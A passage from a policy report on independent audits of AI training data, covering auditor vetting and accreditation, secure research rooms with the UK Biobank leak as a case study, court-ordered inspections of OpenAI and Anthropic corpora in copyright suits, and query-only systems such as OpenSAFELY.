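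Another protection is to split the work so that each auditor sees only part of the company's operations. For a training corpus, one auditor might study the web filters while another studies the fine-tuning data. Whether this reduces the danger depends on what the secret is. Suppose each auditor has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking what they see. If one auditor sees everything, the chance that the whole recipe leaks is 2 percent. If five auditors each see a fifth, the chance that all of it leaks is tiny, but the chance that at least one fifth leaks is nearly 10 percent.

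Splitting access among auditors therefore suits a data mixture, which is worth most when complete. It works badly for a supplier's name or a document about weapons, where leaking one piece does all the damage, unless only one auditor sees that piece. Splitting can also hide problems from the auditors. A filter that looks reasonable alone may look suspicious beside the fine-tuning data, so somebody has to put the findings together. Brundage and colleagues give that job to a lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit. The lead could do much of it from the others' written findings, without seeing all the raw data.

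### Who chooses the auditor

Vetting can give developers a respectable pretext for keeping critics out. A company that picks its own auditors can choose lenient ones. Even if someone else picks them, a company that controls the security screening can find reasons to reject candidates it expects to be critical. Auditors who aren't corrupt may still go easy on the company if they know a harsh report could lose them future work.

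In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to the companies' own risk teams. Krywko reports two objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to a company's people above all, because a million documents are useless to someone who can't ask what they mean. Short visits and rotating teams would let auditors question staff while limiting the chance that they become friends.

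To limit conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor own no shares in the audited company and that everyone else on the audit declare theirs. Because there are so few experts, they would still let recent employees of AI companies take narrow technical roles under someone else's lead. Fees should never depend on the findings. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that do not rely on the audited company, and they require payment from another source for the two most demanding of their four levels of audit.

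The stronger answer to the objection is to have a public body decide who is fit to audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with specialist qualifications, for example in biosecurity, and an "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audits and revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Their model is the US body that has overseen company auditors since the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body's board would need many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. A developer that called an accredited auditor unqualified or untrustworthy would then be contradicting the public body.

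Accreditation alone still lets the developer choose the accredited auditor it prefers. The British system for public records would also give the developer a veto, since a project normally needs the data owner's approval before it reaches the panel. The Digital Services Act handles this better because the regulator approves the particular researchers and the Act limits what the company can object to. For a training corpus, a public body could also assign the auditor, and the developer could object on specific grounds, such as the auditor's recent work for a competitor.

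A public body can also fail, as the American agencies did when they stopped reviewing applications and so kept researchers out without rejecting anyone. If accreditation becomes the only way to inspect a training corpus, a government can end inspections by letting applications pile up, whether because it dislikes the inspections or because it underfunds the office. A fixed deadline would help only if missing it had a consequence, such as passing the application to a second accrediting body.

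## Secure rooms and controlled research platforms

A secure research environment is a locked room or remote platform where approved people analyse confidential data that they may not take away. It is meant to keep the data in even when vetting fails. Charles Littlejohn, the contractor who leaked American tax records, passed his vetting and then got the files out through the computer system. Such environments, which statistical offices have run for years, are an obvious model for AI audits.

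### Inside a session

An analyst with an approved project typically logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This opens a familiar desktop that runs on the data custodian's server. The analyst's machine receives only pictures of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The project folder holds only datasets the custodian approved, so someone studying wages will not see hospital records.

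The server comes with common statistical software, and in a strict environment it has no internet connection. An analyst who wants to add a program or a list of postcodes sends it to the custodian's staff, who check it before loading it. The check keeps malicious software off the server and stops analysts from bringing in a second dataset, such as an electoral register, to put names to anonymous records.

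The environment blocks the usual ways of getting data out, including email, printing, USB sticks and pasting text into a window on the analyst's own computer. It also keeps a log, which may record each login, the files the analyst opens and the commands they run.

When the analyst has a result, such as a table of average wages by region, they save it in a separate folder and ask for its release. A member of staff then checks it for anything that could reveal a person's details, like an average based on two people. This review is called output checking, and the technical gate that holds the file until it passes is called the airlock. Without an airlock the other precautions are weak, because an analyst can copy the raw data into a new file, call it a result and download it.

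### A room, an office or the cloud

A custodian can have analysts work at a screen in a room it supervises, as at the 37 American census laboratories. It can also let them connect from an approved office at their own institution, or from anywhere through a cloud platform.

| | Supervised room | Approved office | Cloud platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A room and staff for the host, and travel for the analyst | A private office at each institution | Expensive to build, and analysts may pay for their computing |
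| Delay | Travel and opening hours | Approval of the office, then little | Little once the account is open |
| Main remaining risks | Memory and notes | Photographs and colleagues who can see the screen | Photographs, shared logins and, if the airlock is weak, large downloads |

How much harm a camera can do depends on the size of the secret. If a screen shows 500 words, photographing the K2 Team's corpus of 22 trillion tokens would take about 33 billion pictures. The data mixture would fit in one picture, but banning phones from the room does little to protect it because an auditor with a good memory could memorize it.

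Shared logins are mainly a problem with remote access. A cloud platform checks a password and perhaps a code, which an analyst can share with a colleague, while a guard at a secure room can check each visitor's face against a list.

### How UK Biobank lost control of its data

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. In April 2026, some of that data appeared for sale online. The fullest account is its Oversight Committee's report, which UK Biobank (2026) published that June.

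When the charity opened its data to researchers in 2012, it had no secure platform. Approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract promising to keep the data secure, not to share it, and to delete it when the project ended. The files contained no names, addresses or health service numbers, and identified each participant by a code.

By 2020 the charity was about to add whole genome sequences, which were too large for researchers to download. It began building a cloud platform that year with £20 million from Wellcome, a foundation that funds health research. It opened the platform to all approved researchers in September 2021, but they could still download almost everything except the genomes. In mid-2024 the charity made the platform the default, stopped nearly all new downloads and marked its own data files as non-downloadable.

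Researchers still needed to take out their results, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. Users had to complete training and were forbidden to take out participants' records. But the platform had no airlock, so no person or program checked whether a downloaded file was a graph or a copy of those records. The charity estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it was planning an automated system for 2027.

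On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed to say that UK Biobank data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records. One of the three described records, including coded diagnoses, for all 500,000 participants.

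The participant codes differ between projects, so staff could trace even a screenshot to the project that had received the data. They traced one listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where the lead researcher said that a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put it up for sale. Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee. The remaining listing is still unexplained. Its screenshot matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital examined in its own inquiry matched a different project, in Shanghai.

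The charity believes that in all three cases someone altered the data and then exported it from the platform. If so, they used the gap that the 2024 changes had left open.

On 23 April, the day a minister told Parliament what had happened, the charity closed the platform to everyone. It emailed 28,582 researchers about the closure, stopped analyses that were still running, and banned four hospitals. Alibaba took down the listings, and the charity believes that nobody bought the data. However, the charity's contractor obtained an extract from one of the sellers, so others could have obtained data even though no sales are known.

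The data did not include names, which limited the harm but did not remove it. Hallam's *UK* (2026), a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, gives the minister's examples of what the sellers may have had, including month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and mental health. The minister could not fully guarantee that nobody would identify a participant from such details.

### Logs, hospitals and the word of the accused

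The committee acknowledges that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals said, which it had little chance to verify. The hospitals had an obvious interest in blaming someone outside the approved team. Their accounts may be true, but a lead researcher who had sold the data would also have had good reason to blame an outsider.

Complete logs would help by showing which account exported a file, but they could not identify the person if colleagues shared that account. The company that runs the platform supplied backup logs going back to mid-2024, and the charity had started reading them by the time the report came out. The committee warned that these logs might be incomplete.

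The company also monitored the platform for suspicious activity such as unusual downloads, but it could raise an alert only after the data had left the platform. The charity's separate controls for spotting its data in public missed the listings. An independent risk expert appointed by the committee concluded that the charity might never have learned of the sales without the anonymous email.

People disagree about how thorough the review was. medConfidential (2026), a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of health records, says the report is neither comprehensive nor forensic. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, praises it for examining the whole chain of events, not just the immediate cause. The report is candid about gaps, but the committee's chair already led the charity's audit and risk committee, and its secretary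 was the charity's general counsel, one of the executives the committee interviewed. An AI developer that investigated a leak from its own inspection room would face the same doubts.

### Five Safes on paper

UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, and its report explains how it interpreted each one. Its approach to two of them was fairly solid, since it reviewed projects before approving them and removed direct identifiers from the data.

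"Safe people" meant that the charity vetted researchers, including with background checks. But two of the three hospitals blamed people who had never applied. To find out who was using the data, the charity relied largely on each institution to confirm once a year that everyone with access was on the register.

"Safe settings" meant that institutions had signed a contract with strict security requirements. The charity relied on this promise and did not control the computers where researchers kept their downloads. In the charity's defence, the report says that the technology behind today's secure platforms was not available in 2012. This is partly fair, since few custodians had to serve so many researchers around the world. Still, the UK's statistical office was already considering a controlled facility for academics in 2003.

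The charity's weakest interpretation was of "safe outputs", which it took to mean reviewing researchers' publications. A publication may appear years after the data has left and contains only what the researchers chose to print, so reviewing it would not reveal that someone had sold stolen records.

In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the platform as operating "seemingly without output checking" and noted that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank also knew about the lack of output checks. In 2025, it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, to keep family doctors' records off the platform until checks were in place. Data already on the platform remained exposed.

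### Copies that nobody can recall

An airlock cannot protect data that researchers downloaded before it was introduced. According to UK Biobank, more than 4,000 projects received downloads between 2012 and mid-2024. About 1,200 of them were still running in April 2026, and the last had until April 2027 to finish and delete their copies. Around 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted the data.

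Even a confirmation of deletion does not prove that every copy is gone. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the custodian cannot tell how many copies exist. The contract allows the charity to audit deletion, but an auditor can inspect only the devices they know about and could miss a forgotten backup that still holds the data.

The report says that an incident like this one "should no longer be possible" once output checking is in place, but that is true at most for exports from the platform. The Second Xiangya project also held data it had downloaded in earlier years, so someone there could have sold a copy without using the platform.

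Researchers had already exposed downloaded data by accident. Journals often require authors to publish their analysis code, and some authors uploaded participants' data along with it to the code-sharing site GitHub. One such dataset held millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026). UK Biobank told participants that this had happened in a small proportion of cases among more than 20,000 approved scientists.

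The careers site Academic Jobs reports 198 takedown notices in a year. The figure is second-hand, and notices are a poor measure of exposures because one notice might cover several files and some exposed files probably went unnoticed. Other people can copy a file before its owner removes it.

### The slow reopening

UK Biobank stopped accepting requests for new download exemptions in July 2026 (UK Biobank, *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?*, 2026). Its chief executive then set out a timetable in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) for letting researchers back onto the platform in phases from September, at first without downloads. Staff would start checking a limited number of results by hand later in the year, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The annex to the Oversight Committee's report gives a later date for the automated system, between April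 and June 2027.

The automated system relies on unproven technology, since custodians have so far had people check outputs. According to UK Biobank's tender document, the software will search each file for sensitive information and rate the file red, amber or green.

UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists other conditions for reopening the platform. Outside experts must confirm that it is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must also be satisfied. The charity is also restricting uploads from untrusted sources. Institutions regain access only if they have met all their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects. This gives them a stronger reason to delete the data than a reminder letter did, but it still doesn't prove that they have deleted it.

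The platform was still closed in mid-September. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), the chief executive announced on 22 October that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met the requirements, but he was still waiting for official approval. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December to hear about a "staged reopening".

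The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out expectations for government-funded organisations that hold human genomic data. It covers how they should decide who gets access, how approved users should reach the data, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. For security, it refers to existing requirements on computer systems and staff.

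This is guidance, so it may matter less than data suppliers' leverage. NHS England could insist on output checks because the charity wanted its records. An AI developer that collected its training data from the open web has no supplier that can insist on such checks, so the pressure would have to come from a regulator or a court.

### When the data is a training corpus

Size alone is not a reason to refuse an inspection. At about four bytes per token, 22 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 90 terabytes. A million hours of video, at a gigabyte an hour, would add about a petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes. DNAnexus (2023), the company that supplies UK Biobank's platform, reported that the platform held more than 28 petabytes in 2023. Copying a training dataset to an auditor's office would be slow and risky, so the auditor should work where the data is stored.

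Searching the data takes a lot of computing power. To cover all of Olmo's data, the search for reworded test questions would have needed up to about 1,600 chip-days, or about $115,000 for one question at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. If the auditor has to pay, it will leave many questions unasked, and if the developer pays, it can limit how much computing the auditor gets. The terms of access should therefore include a fixed amount of computing that the auditor can use without explaining each search.

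Too little computing power can also weaken security. UK Biobank's *Applying for a data access exemption* offered temporary downloads to researchers who needed more processing power or special software, or who found the cloud too expensive. About 200 institutions held exemptions from the download ban, and each exemption put a copy of the data outside the platform. An AI developer would probably refuse such exemptions, and an underpowered room would then prevent the audit.

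Output checking should be easier to staff for an audit than for UK Biobank, which estimated that it would need 80 checkers, about one for every 350 researchers on its mailing list. An audit team of five would produce few enough files for one person to read them all, although that person would have to recognise trade secrets as well as private details. Trained models would be harder to check. The Oversight Committee warned that a model trained on participants' records might later reproduce them, and a checker could not rule this out by reading the model's weights. Any classifier that an auditor trains on the corpus should therefore stay in the secure room.

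The biggest difference is that the developer being audited owns the room. Unlike a census office that logs a visiting economist's commands, a developer that logs an auditor's commands is monitoring its own investigator. If the auditor searches for passages from one novel, the developer learns which author may be about to sue. If the auditor runs many searches on one batch of fine-tuning data, the developer can start preparing its explanation. This is a practical problem because OpenAI has already had copyright plaintiffs inspect its training data in a room it controlled.

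The check on incoming files has a similar drawback. To find out whether secret test questions have leaked into the corpus, an evaluator must bring the questions into the room and search for them. If the developer's staff inspect every incoming file, they will see the questions, and the test will no longer be secret from the company being evaluated.

One remedy is for an independent operator to run the auditor's workspace on the developer's machines. The operator would check incoming files for malicious software, keep the logs, and give the developer the relevant entries only if there were signs of a leak. The developer could still check anything leaving the room for trade secrets. This arrangement requires the developer to trust the operator, and it doesn't fully protect the auditor, because whoever controls the machines may still be able to watch what the auditor does.

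The operator should also be able to suspend one auditor without closing the room to the others. UK Biobank shut out thousands of researchers for months because of a handful of accounts, even though it wanted them back. A developer under investigation might have less incentive to restore access quickly.

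## Court-ordered inspection of AI training data

Copyright owners have searched leading AI developers' training data by suing them. In a US lawsuit, each side must show the other its relevant evidence before trial, a stage called discovery, and a company can't refuse merely because the evidence is a trade secret. When authors and newspapers accused OpenAI and Anthropic of training on their work without permission, the companies had to let lawyers and experts search the training data for evidence against them.

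OpenAI agreed on its first rules for court-ordered inspection of its training data with a group of authors including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. A federal magistrate judge in California adopted the rules in September 2024. According to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024), the inspection was to take place in a secure room, on a computer isolated from the internet and other networks. Futurism adds that the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and that visitors had to show identification, sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave their electronics outside. They could take notes but not copy the data.

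The law firm Sterne Kessler (2025) reports that lawyers in other cases borrowed these rules, and that most such protocols follow the ones litigants already use to inspect an opponent's source code.

### The rules of the room

Two agreements show the clauses in detail. The first is the *Stipulation and Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2024), which the judge in the *New York Times*'s suit against OpenAI approved on 4 October 2024. Microsoft, a defendant in the same suit, accepted nearly identical terms in a stipulation filed the following March (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The second is the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which lawyers for Anthropic and the three authors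 suing it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* submitted to the court in February 2025.

In both cases the company hosts the inspection at its San Francisco offices or at another secure place it chooses. Only people whom the court's confidentiality order allows to see the most sensitive evidence may attend. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, show government photo identification, and sign in and out each day. This vetting is much lighter than in the American census system, which requires fingerprints and interviews. OpenAI's data is also labelled "attorneys' eyes only" to keep it from people at the newspapers who could use it commercially.

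The company puts the data on a secured computer, with a file that lists the datasets and describes their layout. OpenAI must present the files as it keeps them in the ordinary course of business, which should stop it from rearranging them for the visit. If the plaintiffs want extra software or files, they send these to the company several days ahead and pay for any licence.

Visitors may not bring phones, cameras, drives or anything else that can record. They type their notes on a separate computer and copy them onto a drive at the end of the day under the company's supervision. The notes may identify files but not reproduce their contents. The company may watch the visitors only from outside the room, and only to check for unauthorised copying, recording or transmission. Neither agreement expressly forbids the company from logging their searches. OpenAI must also provide a second, unmonitored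 room nearby with internet access, where the visitors can talk.

The plaintiffs can take away copies of some passages by saving them in a folder called "Print Request", with the file name, file path and line numbers of each. The company must either send electronic copies to the plaintiffs' lawyers or object that the request is excessive, unjustified or not for a permitted purpose. If the two sides can't settle the objection, the plaintiffs can take it to the judge.

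In the terms used for research platforms, this is an airlock operated by the company under investigation. The company's control is limited, because it has a deadline, few grounds for refusal and a judge overseeing it. But the company learns from every request exactly which passages its opponents find useful. That matters less to plaintiffs, who will eventually have to show the other side their evidence anyway, than it would to a safety auditor who is still deciding what to investigate.

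The two agreements differ mostly in the details:

| Clause | OpenAI, October 2024 | Anthropic, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 8:30 to 5:00 on business days; with notice, a reasonable effort to let long searches run around the clock | 9:00 to 5:00 on business days |
| Naming visitors | Five business days before their first visit | Three days before their first visit |
| Computer | A laptop connected to the machine that holds the data | A computer with no outside internet access, supplied with the programming language Python and four add-on packages |
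| Extra software | Seven days ahead; OpenAI must approve it but may not refuse unreasonably | Five days ahead; Anthropic installs it unless it objects |
| Notes | May include hit counts, file sizes and match scores; no encryption | May name files and categories of files; Anthropic's lawyers should not read them |
| Passages taken out | "Reasonable and limited" portions; OpenAI answers within seven business days | "Reasonable" portions, which a program may select; Anthropic answers within five business days |
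| Inspection elsewhere | No provision, but plaintiffs keep any separate right to demand copies | Possible if both sides agree |

Neither company has to prove that the files on the computer are the ones it trained on, and proving this is a separate technical problem. OpenAI may add data that it finds later, and the plaintiffs may ask for data that they learn about elsewhere. The plaintiffs therefore depend on the company's honesty and their own investigation.

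### Orders to hand over a copy

OpenAI eventually gave the authors suing it some datasets, in addition to letting them inspect data in a locked room. Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already given them LibGen 1 and LibGen 2, which they alleged contained pirated copies of their books. They also wanted all of "English Colang", a dataset used to train GPT-4. OpenAI offered only the documents of at least 20,000 words, arguing that producing the rest would be burdensome and would put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that the longer documents alone would not reveal every infringement.

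In January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce the complete dataset in its original format. The judge also let the company keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record and told both sides to file an updated security plan under seal. In a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ordered Meta to produce more of its fine-tuning datasets but not the raw data, because producing that much data would have been too burdensome.

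Giving the plaintiffs a copy can free them from the developer's software rules and opening hours. If they search it on their own machines, the developer can no longer watch or interrupt their searches. But a copy lacks the main protection of a secure room. UK Biobank's experience with downloads for some 4,000 projects gives a developer good reason to resist handing one over, even to a few lawyers under a court order.

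### The *New York Times* inspection

The *Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and two months later asked for documents showing how much of its journalism was in the training data. At a hearing on 12 September 2024, OpenAI told Magistrate Judge Ona Wang that it did "not currently have tools" to search the datasets efficiently, and that searching would take either side a very long time. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on laptops. Wang questioned why that would be more efficient but ordered the sandbox. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the *Times* and the *Daily News*, quote the hearing transcript in their July 2026 motion against OpenAI.

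Problems began in the first week of the inspection. On 2 November 2024 the plaintiffs told the court they had experienced "nearly a dozen disruptions". They said OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance, and had shut down searches that were still running.

By 20 November the plaintiffs had spent over 150 hours searching, and they wrote to the court again. They reported that on 14 November OpenAI engineers had erased all the plaintiffs' programs and search results on one of the virtual machines (computers simulated in software) set aside for them. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the file names or folder structure. The plaintiffs said that without these they couldn't reliably show where their articles appeared in the datasets, and that their lawyers and experts would have to redo a week's work. They added that they had no reason to think the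 erasure was deliberate.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account. It says the plaintiffs asked for a change to the machine's setup that wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where they were wrongly storing their results. "No actual data was lost", according to OpenAI, and the plaintiffs only had to run their searches again.

Both sides describe search results that lost their folder structure, and neither claims that the incident destroyed any training data. They disagree about whose mistake it was and how much harm it did. Rerunning the searches may have been simple for OpenAI's engineers, but lawyers and experts had to fly across the country to do it.

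The October agreement does not cover backing up the inspectors' work. The inspectors could record hit counts and file names in their notes, but typing thousands of results onto a separate computer is not a practical backup. A second copy of the results, stored in the same building on a drive that only the inspectors could open, would have prevented the loss without letting any data out.

The plaintiffs had spent months on a secure room so that they could search OpenAI's data themselves. After the erasure, they argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search it. They spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run, and say it supplied the results about nine months after the September hearing.

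### The dispute over what OpenAI could search

On 9 July 2026 the News Plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI told them and the court for two years that it could not search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their articles, although it had always been able to and had already done so. The lead lawyer for the *Times* said that OpenAI had "lied" to the court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

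The motion relies on sworn testimony that an OpenAI employee gave on the company's behalf in April 2026. Judge Wang had ordered this second session after finding that OpenAI's objections and the employee's answers had frustrated the first. The public version of the motion blacks out much of his testimony.

According to the plaintiffs, the testimony concerned Project Giraffe, internal OpenAI work on "regurgitation", which is when a model repeats text it was trained on. They allege that staff on the project built tools to find the plaintiffs' articles in training datasets and assembled tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations to test for repeated text. They say some of this work began before they sued.

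The motion quotes OpenAI's earlier statements in order to attack them. In early 2025, OpenAI said that the Giraffe tool did not do what the plaintiffs were asking for, and that OpenAI had no existing tool that could search for their "intellectual property". A year later, it told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different but closely related question. Both sides could be partly right, because a company might be able to find *Times* articles in a few selected datasets and still have no quick way to search everything. But even partial results would have shown the plaintiffs where to look, and they had asked for documents of this kind in February 2024. Whether OpenAI misled the court depends heavily on testimony that the public cannot read.

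The plaintiffs also say they had spent months trying to obtain a dataset of 78 million ChatGPT conversations when OpenAI told them, in May 2026, that it had been on the training-data inspection machine since April 2025. They say OpenAI either didn't know it was there or had buried it. Either way, the plaintiffs had access to the dataset for a year without recognising it, even though the inspection rules called for a directory of the data. The episode supports Maurice Chiodo's argument that auditors need access to people who can explain the files.

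OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). OpenAI argued that the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and based their request on practices that are routine in heavily contested cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. In March, Wang had put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

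Most of the penalties the plaintiffs want concern ChatGPT's output. They ask the court to find that ChatGPT repeated their articles on a substantial scale, to stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and to instruct the jury accordingly. For the training-data inspection, they mainly want reimbursement, including lawyers' and experts' fees for time spent in the sandbox.

### Nineteen billion redactions

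The same lawsuit included a dispute over 20 million logs of users' ChatGPT conversations. The logs were not training data, but the dispute is a useful warning about redaction.

The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeated their articles. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted a sample of 20 million as a starting point. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) asked to hand over only the relevant conversations from that sample. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and a more senior judge upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) explains that the court gave weight to the combination of the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details, and the existing confidentiality order.

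OpenAI produced the logs in December 2025, after redacting them with an AI tool. The plaintiffs count more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. They quote Wang calling the result "unusable" at a hearing the next month, while OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The plaintiffs say this version still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

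An automatic tool that removes names will also remove the names an auditor is looking for unless someone configures it to keep them. The two sides could have agreed on a list of terms to keep, then tested the tool on a few thousand conversations before running it on 20 million.

For a narrower question about deleted chats, OpenAI had drafted a procedure that would have shown the plaintiffs no conversations. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Order re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), OpenAI would search two samples of five million rows each for agreed keywords and give the plaintiffs only the number of hits per keyword. This would protect users well, but the plaintiffs would have to trust OpenAI to draw the samples and run the searches honestly.

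### Leaks, costs and findings

OpenAI keeps a public list of its complaints about the *Times*, with entries as late as October 2026. In it, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of invading users' privacy and secretly deleting evidence, but not of leaking training data. OpenAI would have had strong reason to mention a leak, so the omission is fairly good evidence that it knows of none from the *Times* inspection, though it is no evidence about what the experts remember.

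Some information became public through the court papers. For example, the name "English Colang" appears in a law firm's newsletter because the authors and OpenAI argued about the dataset in court. The judge sealed the dataset's size and specifications, which would have been more useful to a competitor. Anyone who publishes an audit report will face similar decisions about what to leave out.

The search was fairly cheap. At an assumed $1,000 an hour for lawyers and experts, 150 hours would cost $150,000, plus travel. The legal disputes cost far more. The plaintiffs count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences over the training data and the logs together. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence in the litigation. Few research groups could afford this kind of litigation, though large publishers can.

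The process was also slow. About 16 months passed between the *Times*'s first request and the results of OpenAI's own searches. That delay is tolerable for a copyright claim, because the copying has already happened, but it would be too long for a safety audit.

The inspections have produced few public findings so far. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were asserting claims over 10.8 million works and still awaiting a ruling in November 2026. In the Anthropic case, the judge decided in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The ruling against the pirated library depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books, which download records and witnesses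 can show as well as the corpus can.

The plaintiffs in these cases also had an easier task than many auditors will, because they knew what text they were looking for. Someone checking whether fine-tuning data rewards a model for deception would need more reliable software, more time with the data, and more answers from the people who built it than these inspections provided.

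## Running an auditor's queries without showing the data

The experts who inspected OpenAI's training data had to travel to San Francisco, and they could remember anything they read there. But many audits don't require anyone outside the company to read the data. The auditor can write a program that computes the answer to a question, have the developer run it, and receive only the answer. Health researchers in England already work this way, and two nonprofits have tried it on a small training corpus.

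### From mock data to an answer

The developer first gives the auditor mock data, invented records with the same structure as the real ones. For a training corpus, these could be a few hundred made-up documents in the developer's usual file format, each with a text, a source and a date. The auditor writes a program, for example one that counts the documents containing a certain passage, and runs it on the mock data to check that it works. OpenMined's *PySyft* warns that any result at this stage is "completely meaningless" as an answer to the auditor's question.

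The auditor then sends the program to the developer and explains its purpose. A reviewer approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. If the reviewer approves, the developer runs the program on the real corpus, checks that the result reveals nothing confidential, and sends it to the auditor.

PySyft is free software from the nonprofit OpenMined that manages these steps. According to OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies*, it can limit approval of an auditor's program to a single run on one dataset. A description of PySyft on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, outlines a stricter setup with two separate servers. The auditor can reach only the server with the mock data. The real data stays on a server inside the developer's network, and an employee forwards the approved results.

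Companies more often give outsiders a fixed set of queries. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* points out that each new kind of question needs new engineering work. With mock data, auditors can write their own queries, but they still need permission to run them.

### OpenSAFELY

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford built OpenSAFELY during the COVID-19 pandemic to analyse family doctors' records. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenSAFELY* that the system covers more than 99 percent of England's population. The records stay in the data centres of the two companies that already store them. Most secure research environments let approved analysts look at individual records on a screen, but OpenSAFELY shows its users only results.

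In OpenSAFELY, a researcher specifies the patients and variables in a purpose-built query language, and the platform generates random mock data to match. The researcher writes the statistical analysis in an ordinary language such as Python or R, tests it on the mock data and submits it. The platform then runs the code automatically, as the Bennett Institute (2025) explains. No one has to review each program, partly because staff have already vetted the project and will check the results. The query language also limits researchers to pre-specified variables, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*.

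Researchers view their tables inside the secure environment, and two trained checkers must approve anything that leaves it. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most requests take less than seven days. Most checks take under 30 minutes, so requests probably spend most of that time waiting for a checker.

OpenSAFELY's most unusual feature is that it publicly logs everything researchers run on real patient data. For example, its jobs site shows that a named researcher at the University of Manchester successfully ran code for a study of pregnancy records on 12 June 2026 (request 26291). The log also shows a failed attempt by the same researcher earlier that afternoon. Researchers must publish their code within 12 months of first running it on real data. This makes it harder to run many analyses and report only the one that worked.

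By spring 2026, analysts at 30 organisations had used the platform for more than 200 projects and published more than 100 outputs, according to OpenSAFELY (2026). The platform handled only COVID-19 research until February 2026, when NHS England opened it to other subjects at £25,000 per project, as the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced. OpenSAFELY's minutes (2026) show that over 80 percent of doctors' practices had agreed to the wider service by January. The wider service is still a pilot and will run until 31 March 2027 unless the government extends it, according to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform*.

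An AI developer could copy the mock data and the log, but the query language would be harder to adapt. OpenSAFELY's database leaves out doctors' free-text notes, so researchers work mostly with codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests. A training corpus is mostly free text. No short list of variables could cover everything an auditor might look for in it, so somebody would have to review more of the auditors' programs.

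### Auditing recommendation algorithms

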